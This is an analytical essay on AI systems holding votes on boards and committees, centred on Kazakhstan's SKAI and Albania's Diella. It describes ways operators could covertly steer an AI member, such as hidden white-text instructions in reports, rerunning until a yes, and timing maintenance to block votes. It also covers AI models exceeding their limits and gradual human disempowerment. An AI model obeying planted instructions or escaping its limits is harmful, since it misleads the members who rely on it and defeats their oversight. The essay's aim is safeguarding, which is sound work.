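A council leader could ask ten AI systems to vote in private on next year's proposals, then appoint the one whose answers suit him. This would take an afternoon, and nobody would have to tamper with the appointed system afterwards. Bodies have always chosen members whose views they like, but they can't test human candidates this way. The rejected systems' answers may be the only evidence of how he chose, so the committee has to keep them.

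An AI trained on a committee's past decisions learns the committee's habits, even though those decisions look like neutral training material. If the committee has approved 98% of the proposals it received, an AI that always votes yes will match it 98% of the time. Standing instructions can tilt the vote further. "Give great weight to a balanced budget" and "give great weight to access for older residents" are both reasonable instructions, and either could decide what happens to the library.

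The clerk who sends out the papers can influence an AI member without access to its software. If the clerk leaves out a survey of library users, a human member may have heard about it from a neighbour, but the AI may have only what it receives. Whoever writes a report could also hide an instruction to the AI in white text that people don't see.

Someone has to turn the AI's output into a vote, and this step is easy to overlook. For example, the AI might support closing the branch provided that a mobile library replaces it. If the ballot allows only yes or no, someone has to decide which one that answer counts as. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. If the AI supports closure in 40% of runs, an operator who stops at the first yes has a 78% chance of getting one within three runs. A record of the last run alone would look ordinary because it would not show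 the earlier runs, so the committee should fix the number of runs beforehand.

An update to an AI member can change how it votes, even if nobody intends it to. The committee can check for this by giving last year's 50 proposals to both the old and new versions. If the new version votes differently on six, members can review those six before they accept the update.

An operator who sees the AI's draft vote early could take the system down for maintenance whenever it is about to vote no, so that it votes yes or not at all. Each interruption would have an innocent explanation, and the pattern would appear only when somebody compared the records of the interruptions with those of the draft votes. An operator who keeps both sets of records can also edit them, so an outside party, such as an auditor, should get a copy before each vote.

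### SKAI at Samruk-Kazyna

SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) is the best-documented AI member with a vote. It sits on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which holds the state's stakes in oil, railways, electricity and telecommunications. The government is the fund's only shareholder and elects its board, which the prime minister chairs.

The government elected SKAI to the board of the Samruk-Kazyna fund on 26 September 2025, a day after a presidential aide left the board. The lawyer Ospanov (2025) reports in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that the fund told the stock exchange SKAI was an independent director. In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights.

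SKAI first took part in a meeting in October. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), it reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge. The same account lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. It doesn't explain how the number of contracts rose 17-fold while the number of producers fell. The fund may have changed how it counts, or someone may have mistyped a figure, but a director should ask why the numbers differ so much. The fund's chief executive told Birchall that SKAI "voted on all the items" at that meeting.

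In January 2026, the fund's head of digitalisation told a government briefing that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, with three to seven items each. SKAI had produced a conclusion on every item and decided on that basis, and it had voted in favour of almost everything, like the other directors, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*. The fund's annual report, in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, says SKAI attended six of seven meetings in 2025. The report attributes the missed meeting to "objective reasons", the same explanation it gives for every absent director.

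The government, or an organisation under it, controls most of the points in the table. The government elects SKAI and can remove it. The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the underlying language model, Alem LLM. The fund uploaded the board's material from 2008 onward, and its portfolio companies supply production and financial figures through a platform called SKAI Data. Four of them, including the national oil company, had connected by January 2026, according to Profit.kz's *«Самрук-Казына» планирует получить эффект в $1,3 млрд от внедрения ИИ*. In its announcements, the fund does not give SKAI's standing instructions or say who turns its conclusions into votes or who approves updates.

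### What "independent" means for SKAI

A company wants independent directors because they are free to vote against its managers. They have other income and a reputation to protect, and nobody can change their opinions overnight.

SKAI has no salary, friends or career, so it trivially passes some of the usual tests of independence. The fund claims that the independence of SKAI's analysis "significantly reduces the influence of the human factor". But an AI member most needs to be independent of its operator, and SKAI's operator is the fund whose managers the board supervises. The government also elects the four human independent directors and can decline to re-elect them, but it can't rewrite them between meetings as an operator can rewrite an AI system.

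The usual idea of independence fits an AI member badly, as the fund's conflict-of-interest rules show. Under Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, members declare their conflicts when they take office and don't vote where they have one. SKAI runs on a supercomputer that belongs to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies, which raises the question of whether it should abstain when the board votes on Kazakhtelecom. Its figures also come from companies whose results the board reviews, which gives those companies a way to influence one of their reviewers.

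On 14 November 2025, while SKAI was a member, the board elected the head of digitalisation to the fund's management board (KASE, *Composition of Management Board of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed*, 2025). Two months later, he reported on SKAI's votes. If his department can change SKAI's instructions, SKAI was entitled to vote on promoting someone who could change how it votes. SKAI may not have taken part, because it missed one meeting and the published records don't show whether it was this one.

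The fund doesn't use the label consistently either. Its annual report lists SKAI as a "Member" and only four people as "Independent Director". Its sustainability report also lists four independent directors, all human. Only independent directors may join the audit committee, and SKAI isn't on any committee.

The test of an AI member's independence should be whether anyone who wants a particular result could change its vote without the other members finding out, rather than whether it has personal ties. A company could make such interference harder by setting the AI's instructions for a full term of office, letting only the human independent directors approve changes, and giving the logs to an outside firm. Even then, an AI that learned from the board's past decisions could share the board's blind spots.

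### What near-unanimous votes can show

The board considered 79 items at its 21 meetings in 2025, or just under four per meeting. At that rate, SKAI cast about 23 votes over six meetings, nearly all in favour.

These votes show that SKAI rarely, if ever, changed a result by voting. Until 20 December, six people sat on the board with it. If all six voted, its vote could decide a motion only when they split 3–3, and they nearly always agreed.

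The votes show much less about whether SKAI examines the proposals. Suppose managers and committees drop most weak proposals early, so that 95% of those that reach the board deserve to pass. An AI that judges every proposal correctly would then vote yes 23 times in a row 31% of the time, while an AI that somebody has set to vote yes would always do so. A run of 23 yes votes would therefore raise the odds that the AI is fixed rather than a perfect judge by a factor of only 3.3. If 99% of proposals deserve to pass, the factor is 1.3. Outsiders also can't tell from the tally whether human directors who approve everything read their papers.

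The exceptions would be more informative than all the other votes, because if SKAI opposed a proposal that the other directors supported, nobody had fixed its vote at yes. BAQ.KZ's report of the briefing includes no such proposal, and "almost everything" may just have been cautious wording.

Nor can agreement show who followed whom, since the directors may have adopted SKAI's conclusions or ignored them completely.

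The fund could learn more by giving SKAI altered proposals, such as a real one with the purchase price raised by half, and checking whether its vote changes. Old proposals would make a poor test because SKAI already has the board's decisions on them and might repeat those.

### Whether SKAI's votes count

Kazakhstan's company law, like Delaware's and Germany's, requires a director to be a natural person. QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, asked the country's financial regulator about SKAI's appointment and published the reply in January 2026. According to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, the regulator answered that the natural-person rule, in Article 54(1) of the law on joint-stock companies, applies to every such company, whoever owns it. It added that the fund's governance code has no rules on AI, and that an independent director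 needs professional judgement and personal responsibility. QAMS has also asked the Prosecutor General for a legal assessment.

The fund defended itself in a letter to QAMS by arguing that a special law governs it. Under Article 8(1) of that law, the board consists of a chairperson and members whom the sole shareholder elects. Ospanov replies that this settles who elects directors but not who is eligible, and that general company law applies wherever the special law has no rule. On the fund's reading, the government could presumably also elect a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's general company law doesn't allow. Ospanov and the regulator seem to have the better argument.

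Even if the appointment were lawful, it is unclear how SKAI could vote when the board doesn't meet. The board made most of its 2025 decisions by absentee vote, in which members return ballots without meeting. Ospanov asked in December 2025 who would sign SKAI's ballot. SKAI had already taken part in at least one absentee vote, since it took part in six meetings that year and the board met in person only five times. Somebody had to complete SKAI's ballot or record its choice in another way. Article 54(1) also forbids directors to delegate their functions, and a court could treat an employee who signs for SKAI as a delegate.

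The quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part, raises a similar problem. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice, gives the size of the board as "eight people", including SKAI. Suppose the quorum is half of the members, and three people and SKAI return ballots. The vote is valid if SKAI counts as a member, because four of eight members have taken part, but invalid if it doesn't, because only three of seven have.

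So far this has probably made no difference. Five human directors took part in every meeting in 2025, enough for such a quorum without SKAI, and the decisions were nearly unanimous, so they would have passed without its vote. Few people could challenge the decisions in court anyway. Under Article 58, directors can do so only if they missed the meeting or voted against the decision, and the only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI.

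Still, the board decides on large bond issues and acquisitions, and investors dislike even a small risk that a court will undo one. Ospanov advises those who do business with the fund to get a written promise of compensation in case a decision SKAI took part in turns out to be invalid.

In June 2026, Kazakhstan's national railway company, which the fund owns, described SKAI in a draft document for a share listing in Hong Kong. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis" that the sole shareholder appointed to improve transparency and decision-making. It neither confirms nor withdraws SKAI's vote, and it gives no end date for the pilot. It also leaves out the presidential aide who had joined the board in April, so its omissions are weak evidence. Samruk-Kazyna now also calls SKAI a platform that "has been used in the work of the Board of Directors",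 which sounds more like a tool than a member. SKAI seems to have kept its seat, but its vote has no legal effect under the regulator's reading, and outsiders can't tell whether the board still counts that vote.

Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana, became the fund's chief executive on 1 December 2026. The same day, President Tokayev criticised ineffective boards of directors and gave the government a month to prepare reforms. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) mentions no change to SKAI's seat, and his appointment wouldn't end it, because only the government can remove a board member. Kassymbek could still make the seat meaningless if his staff stopped running the system. The reforms could also affect the seat, since the government has to reconsider how the fund's boards work.

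### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Albania gave its AI system a higher title than Kazakhstan did, but went less far in practice. In September 2025, its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and take charge of public procurement. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's online portal. DW reports that Rama promised public tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

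Diella's ministerial role has little legal basis. Formally, Diella is closer to an assistant whose work Prime Minister Rama signs than to a minister. President Bajram Begaj had given Rama a mandate to form a government, and analysts told the press that this included authority for Diella's "creation and functioning". According to CP24 (2025), Begaj avoided calling it a ministerial post. Diella wasn't among the 16 cabinet members he approved on 15 September. The decree made it part of Rama's responsibilities, so the avatar used his speaking time when it addressed parliament, as Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* describes. Fortune (2025) reports that parliament then approved the cabinet's programme with 82 of 140 votes while the opposition boycotted the vote.

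Diella doesn't award contracts either. In September 2026, the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished its technical specifications, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The article also reports that Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own. The government's target for using AI in procurement is now autumn 2027, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

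Rama has also made the plan more modest. In November 2026 he said that Diella would keep a virtual file on each business, so bidders would no longer have to collect documents, and that AI would analyse risks and prepare paperwork (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). He has announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). If the government keeps that promise, these checks are a better safeguard than an incorruptible minister, because losing bidders have a strong motive to look for mistakes.

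AKSHI, the state agency for digital services, operates Diella and developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that AKSHI officials rigged tenders for a criminal group that won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. They have charged the agency's director, who is under house arrest. Nothing so far suggests that anybody used Diella for this. But if Diella ever awards contracts, the people at AKSHI who configure it could favour a bidder by changing one criterion, and bidders would know whom to bribe. Diella's avatar told parliament that it had no personal ambitions or interests, but that would not prevent this kind of corruption.

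The opposition Democratic Party has asked Albania's Constitutional Court to settle who answers for Diella's decisions. The decree makes Rama responsible for the office, but according to El País, nobody has named a person who is legally responsible for what the system decides. In a separate case, the actor Anila Bisha sued the government in February 2026, claiming that officials used her face and voice for the avatar without her consent (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

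### Keeping an AI member within its limits

Even an honest operator has to make sure an AI member does only what its seat allows. A board might let an AI read its papers and vote, but not write to the staff, open personnel files or make payments.

AI models don't always follow even clear instructions, so a board shouldn't rely on instructions alone to limit what an AI member can do. It should enforce the limits outside the model, by never giving the AI the passwords and connections it would need to exceed them. To vote, the AI only needs to read the papers and return a yes, a no or an abstention with its reasons, which a person or separate software can then record. If the AI tries to open a file it isn't allowed to see, the software should block the attempt and report it to the chair, because even a failed attempt is a reason to reconsider whether the AI should keep its seat.

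These restrictions may make an AI vote less well, because it has only the papers and can't question the finance department or look up live sales figures. But each added connection would give the AI another way to exceed its role and give outsiders another way to influence it. The restrictions also can't stop an AI from arguing for something outside its remit, so the chair still has to keep it to the agenda, as with any other member.

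SKAI's builders have taken some of these precautions by running it on closed infrastructure without access to the open internet. But the fund is also extending the SKAI name to agents for procurement, finance, hiring and legal work, which it is combining into a single assistant and spreading to its portfolio companies. When many boards use one owner's AI, they risk sharing its errors. The fund wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years. If the system that votes on a purchasing plan shares accounts and permissions with the agents that carry it out, restricting its role on the board will do little to restrict what it can do. To prevent this, the fund would have to give the voting system its own account, with no power to buy anything.

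## Arguments for and against AI membership

A decision-making body needs a reason to have an AI member, even if nobody can secretly steer the AI and it never exceeds its limits. Most arguments for AI membership are reasons to listen to an AI. Giving it a vote requires a further reason, because that vote can help defeat people who have heard the AI's case and rejected it.

### An AI may know more

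Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ told Birchall that AI can "assimilate information quickly and dissect years of data". This suggests an argument for membership:

1. Part-time members can't read or remember everything that matters to a decision.
2. An AI can take in far more of it.
3. A body decides better if those who know most take part.
4. So the AI should be a member.

Some directors already doubt their colleagues' expertise. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covered about 600 directors of American public companies. Among those who wanted to replace a fellow director, 39% cited insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% in 2025.

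The argument's weak point is that "take part" need not mean voting. A company's lawyer knows more law than its directors and can advise them without a vote. Brian Stafford, who runs the board-software firm Diligent, told Birchall that clients ask for an AI expert on the Middle East or on sustainability, which could make them less reliant on outside advisers, who don't vote either.

The argument supports giving the AI a vote only if members make poor use of what it tells them. They sometimes do, since people working with an AI that outperforms them tend to do worse than the AI alone. This is a case for a vote when a question has a correct answer and the body has checked the AI's record on similar questions, but few questions that reach a board meet both conditions.

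### An AI can disagree without losing friends

A director who opposes the chief executive's favourite deal may lose a friend or even their board seat, so some good objections go unspoken. An AI member would have no friends or career to lose, so it could raise those objections.

Stafford makes a version of this argument. He describes a company that buys many others, where one director asks an AI to argue against every deal. This spares the directors some "awkward" arguments. Boards may well need this help, because they tend to recruit people who fit in. In PwC's survey, 81% of directors rated alignment with the board's culture as very important in their next candidate, and only 27% said the same of specialised expertise.

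However, an AI that opposes every deal also opposes the good ones, so the board learns nothing from its opposition. Only its reasons are useful, and members can consider those without counting its vote. If the AI had one of five votes, every deal would need the support of three of the four people, a rule the board could adopt without an AI.

An AI could also discourage people from dissenting. One chief executive told Stafford, half in jest, that he would immediately replace a couple of his directors with AI, and asked to get it for half what he paid them. "I want to make them nervous," he said. Nervous directors are less likely to object, and a chief executive who controls the AI's instructions can also stop it from objecting.

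### An AI can speak for people who are absent

Decisions about housing, energy or fishing affect people who aren't born yet, as well as animals and ecosystems. None of them can take part in the decision, and groups tend to neglect interests that nobody voices. In *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024) propose using generative AI to put these interests into words. They call the result "AI Voice".

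They separate the right to voice from the right to decide, which gives an AI four possible roles:

| | No right to decide | Right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **No right to voice** | Facilitator: sets aside time on the agenda for absent groups | Optimiser: divides conservation money by fixed criteria |
| **Right to voice** | Consultant: advises on what a growing city would do to local wildlife | Collaborator: proposes and votes on a wildlife board |

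Scheuermann and Aristidou see promise in all four, but warn that the right to decide raises harder questions about moral and legal responsibility. They want people with relevant expertise, such as biologists, to check what the AI says and help decide which rights it gets.

Future generations can't correct an AI that speaks for them. If a planning group is considering whether to drain a marsh and build 200 homes, the AI representing the residents of 2100 could say that they would want the marsh, or that they would want somewhere to live. Both are plausible, and the operator's instructions may determine which one the group hears.

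This does little harm if the AI can speak but not vote. Members can question its claims, and even a one-sided advocate may remind them of something they had ignored. But if the AI has a vote, its operator in effect gets an extra vote in the name of people who never chose a representative. It is also unclear how many votes future people should have. One vote in nine is arbitrary, but if votes were proportional to population, the living might never win. The proposal is therefore a poor argument for giving the AI a vote, though it is a good argument for letting it speak.

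### A voter should bear the consequences

McEnteggart also told Birchall, as a reason against AI directors, that a bot can't be personally responsible in law and that nobody can vouch that it is fit and proper to sit on a board. The moral argument behind this is that people who decide for others should stand to lose something if they decide carelessly. On this argument, an AI shouldn't vote because it can't lose savings, reputation or freedom.

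Fairness is a better reason than carefulness to want members to have something at stake. Neighbours who vote on a flood wall will have to live behind it, and they can reasonably object if an AI that flooding can't harm casts the deciding vote. Having something at stake also makes members careful, but an AI may read every page without it, and the body can test how careful the AI is.

Decision-making bodies don't require every member to be affected by their decisions. A retired doctor on a hospital's ethics panel won't have the operations that the panel discusses. It seems more reasonable to require that most of the people on the body support any motion it passes, so that enough people have to answer for it. On a body of four people and an AI, the AI's vote would then never change the result, because a motion would need three of the four people, and three votes are already a majority of five.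 On a body of five people and an AI, the AI could block a motion that the people support by three to two, but it could never carry one that most of them oppose.

### People should understand, and be able to remove, those who govern them

The philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argues:

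1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far they can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher adapts an argument by David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If public decisions are legitimate because they lead to good results, and some people are better at getting good results, it seems those people should rule. Estlund objects that a procedure must also be justifiable to people by reasons they can understand. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms, whose reasons may be even harder to follow.

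Danaher's example is Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each product wherever there is space. This is efficient, but workers can't find anything without the software's directions. He fears that public decisions could come to depend on software in the same way. In his view, taxpayers would have to be able to examine the factors a system uses to pick out tax evaders, although not every line of its code. Being told that it usually picks them out wouldn't be enough.

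Danaher says algorithms can produce better results and might be less biased than officials, so he doesn't conclude that governments should give them up. But he doubts the obvious remedies. Human reviewers may not understand the system either, or citizens may have to trust the few experts who do. Giving all citizens their own AI assistant might make them more passive. He cites chess teams of people and computers, in which strong human players can be a handicap because they overrule the computer too often.

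A language model can partly address this concern because citizens can ask it for its reasons in plain words. Its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its vote, but councillors aren't always honest about their motives either. Voters can, however, vote out a councillor whose reasons don't convince them.

Another argument against AI membership, which Danaher doesn't make, is that people should be able to remove whoever has power over them, and voters can't directly remove an AI that a council has appointed. A defender could reply that the council can remove the AI at any time, and the voters can remove the council. But voters who like their councillors and dislike the AI would have to vote out the councillors to get rid of it.

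An AI could instead stand for election, as an "AI mayor" has done in Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo with 150,000 people. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), its support fell in later elections, and in 2022 it got 516 votes.

Danaher's argument applies to advice as well as to votes. If a council always follows an adviser that nobody understands, residents have no more say than if the adviser voted. The argument about removal applies more to votes than to advice, because a council can ignore an adviser without removing it.

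### Software can be copied

"One member, one vote" makes members equal only if nobody can buy more members. Software is cheap to copy, so if every AI system gets a vote, the side that can afford the most copies will outvote the others.

Suppose a residents' committee of nine gives a vote to any AI that a member brings. Six people oppose a new road and three support it. If the three supporters bring four copies of a system that favours the road, they win by seven votes to six.

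Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that if people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would have to change to stop these "voting-clones" from deciding elections. One possible rule would require people to share their voting power with their copies. If a resident had four copies, each of the five would then have a fifth of a vote, and the three supporters of the road would still have only three votes.

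A body can also fix the number of AI seats, as most boards fix the number of directors. If there is only one AI seat, running more copies of a system adds no votes. But the same system could hold the single AI seat on 400 councils. Its operator could then change 400 votes with a single instruction, even though each council would still follow "one member, one vote".

Tying each AI to one person might avoid the problem. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes a proposal in which every citizen has a personal agent that could vote for them. Since the agent uses its owner's vote, a second agent would not give the owner a second vote. But the agents would have to represent their owners accurately, and the chapter tests only how well six language models predict Brazilians' views on policy proposals.

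Shulman and Bostrom are mainly concerned with future digital minds whose interests matter morally. This concern also supports an argument for AI votes that doesn't depend on accuracy. If an AI had interests of its own, people would need a good reason to exclude it from decisions that affect it, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that similar exclusions have justified oppression in the past. But equal votes for minds that multiply quickly could soon leave humans a small minority. Organisations that have appointed AI members so far have done so for the AI's usefulness, so they can refuse it a vote without settling this question first.

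### Human influence may shrink by small steps

An AI doesn't have to seize power for people to lose it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. States, economies and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work and thought.
2. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
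3. Competition rewards organisations that replace people and punishes those that don't.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in others, as when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
5. So people could permanently lose control of their future, even if every AI does what its users ask.

One argument against AI membership is based on a comparison with states that live off oil. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and one that doesn't need them as officials, soldiers or police because AI does that work might have even less.

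The same thing could happen on a single board. Suppose a nine-person board replaces its members one at a time with AIs that vote alike, and each replacement makes the board's decisions slightly more accurate. With one AI, five of the eight people must agree to pass a motion it opposes. With three AIs, it takes five of the six people, and with four AIs, all five. Once there are five AIs, the four remaining people can't pass anything the AIs oppose. The fifth replacement is no bigger than the first, and the board may have had an equally good reason for it.

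In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the trend could stall or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that people may notice the trend and still fail to coordinate because the pressure comes from several directions at once.

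The AI appointments so far provide some evidence for Jedlička's view. In Kazakhstan, minority shareholders and the financial regulator objected to SKAI's seat, and Albania's opposition challenged Diella's appointment in the Constitutional Court. But SKAI still has its seat. Both appointments were also public, so opponents had something to object to, which they don't have when a minister privately asks a chatbot what to do.

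Kulveit and colleagues also worry about AI gaining influence without formal membership. They describe politicians who formally make the decisions but increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Keeping AI systems in an advisory role would therefore not be enough to prevent this. They suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, since organisations would have a strong incentive to get around any limit that costs them money.

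### Would an open vote be easier to inspect?

One possible reply to all the arguments against giving AI a vote is that, if people already defer to it privately, refusing it a vote only hides its influence. With an open vote, everybody could at least see which option the AI chose and how much its vote counted.

Companies often have no rules for directors' private use of AI. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 54% of 104 American directors said their company had no guidance on how directors should use AI. This figure doesn't show how often directors defer to AI, and using it can include asking for a summary and then disagreeing with it.

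An open vote doesn't reveal all of an AI's influence. SKAI's votes, for instance, don't show whether the other directors followed it. If a board gives its official AI a vote, directors can still privately ask their own chatbots how to vote, so AI gains a vote while keeping its hidden influence.

The board could get the same information without giving the AI a vote. It could record the AI's recommendation and reasons, have members declare any AI they consulted, and note who changed their mind after hearing from the AI. Outsiders could then see how the AI influenced the decision more easily than from a vote tally.

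One advantage of a vote is that it limits the AI's influence. If three of five directors always follow an AI adviser, the adviser decides everything. An AI that only casts a sealed vote, like the optimiser in Scheuermann and Aristidou's scheme, has one vote and can't persuade anyone. But members can't question a silent AI or learn from it, and the limit fails if they privately consult the same model. The reply is therefore a good argument for disclosure but a much weaker one for a vote.

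### Companies, expert panels and elected bodies

The arguments about legitimacy and removal have less force for companies. If the law let shareholders appoint an AI director, they would mostly be risking their own money, and they can usually sell their shares if they dislike how the company makes decisions. Danaher's argument concerns public bodies, which can compel people to obey. Workers and neighbours can't escape a company's decisions so easily, but they seldom have a vote on its board to lose. The worry about gradual disempowerment is more serious for companies, because one that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't.

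The case for giving an AI a vote is strongest on expert panels that answer factual questions and later learn whether they were right. A panel that reads medical scans, for example, can measure the AI's accuracy and give it a vote on that basis. A panel that decides whether to approve a drug also has to judge how much risk is acceptable. It could let the AI vote on how common a side effect is and leave the approval decision to people.

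Voting in an elected body helps to find the right answer, and it also expresses the idea that citizens govern each other as equals. Making good forecasts doesn't make an AI a citizen. Residents have to pay the taxes that a council sets, and it is hard for them to object by moving away. The arguments about understanding, removal and copying are all strongest for elected bodies. They still allow plenty of AI advice, as long as residents can see it and councillors are free to reject it.

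Another reason to keep seats in citizens' assemblies for people is that members benefit from talking to each other. Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) distinguishes AI that supports a human discussion, AI that takes part in one and AI that replaces it. The article warns that even AI in a supporting role can distort a discussion by misrepresenting people's views in a summary. If AI "digital twins" debate in people's place, the people also lose the benefit of talking to each other, and the assembly fails at part of its job even if it reaches the same decision.

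### Do people accept AI members?

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked the public or committee members directly whether they would accept an AI as a fellow member. The closest questions are about AI making a decision or about how people already use AI.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a public survey. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system", and also chose the best way to make each decision from options with different degrees of human control. They were told to think of today's AI and its obvious developments, not Skynet from the *Terminator* films. Acceptance was lower in the second wave, but someone who rejects a decision made by an AI might still accept an AI with one vote in nine.

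*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich. Participants consistently considered decisions by AI alone illegitimate, and thought AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers.

A 2024 study, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, came closer to asking about shared authority. More than 60% of its sample would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. Respondents may not have realised how much power this gives the AI. If the politicians' 75% is divided equally among them, the AI and just over a third of them can outvote the rest.

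The surveys of directors measure activity more than approval. Arab News' *Middle East boards leading UK, US on AI governance plans* reports that 68% of Saudi directors in Board Intelligence's survey said they were actively reviewing which decisions people should keep, compared with 49% of directors overall. A director could do this to give AI more decisions or fewer. The survey covered just over 400 people in several regions, so the Saudi group was probably small.

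The most direct evidence from committee members is still the essay-ranking experiment by Zheng and colleagues. More of the teachers in it explicitly supported an equal vote for the AI than strongly opposed one. Unlike most people surveyed on the subject, these teachers had just sat on a committee with what they believed was an AI member.
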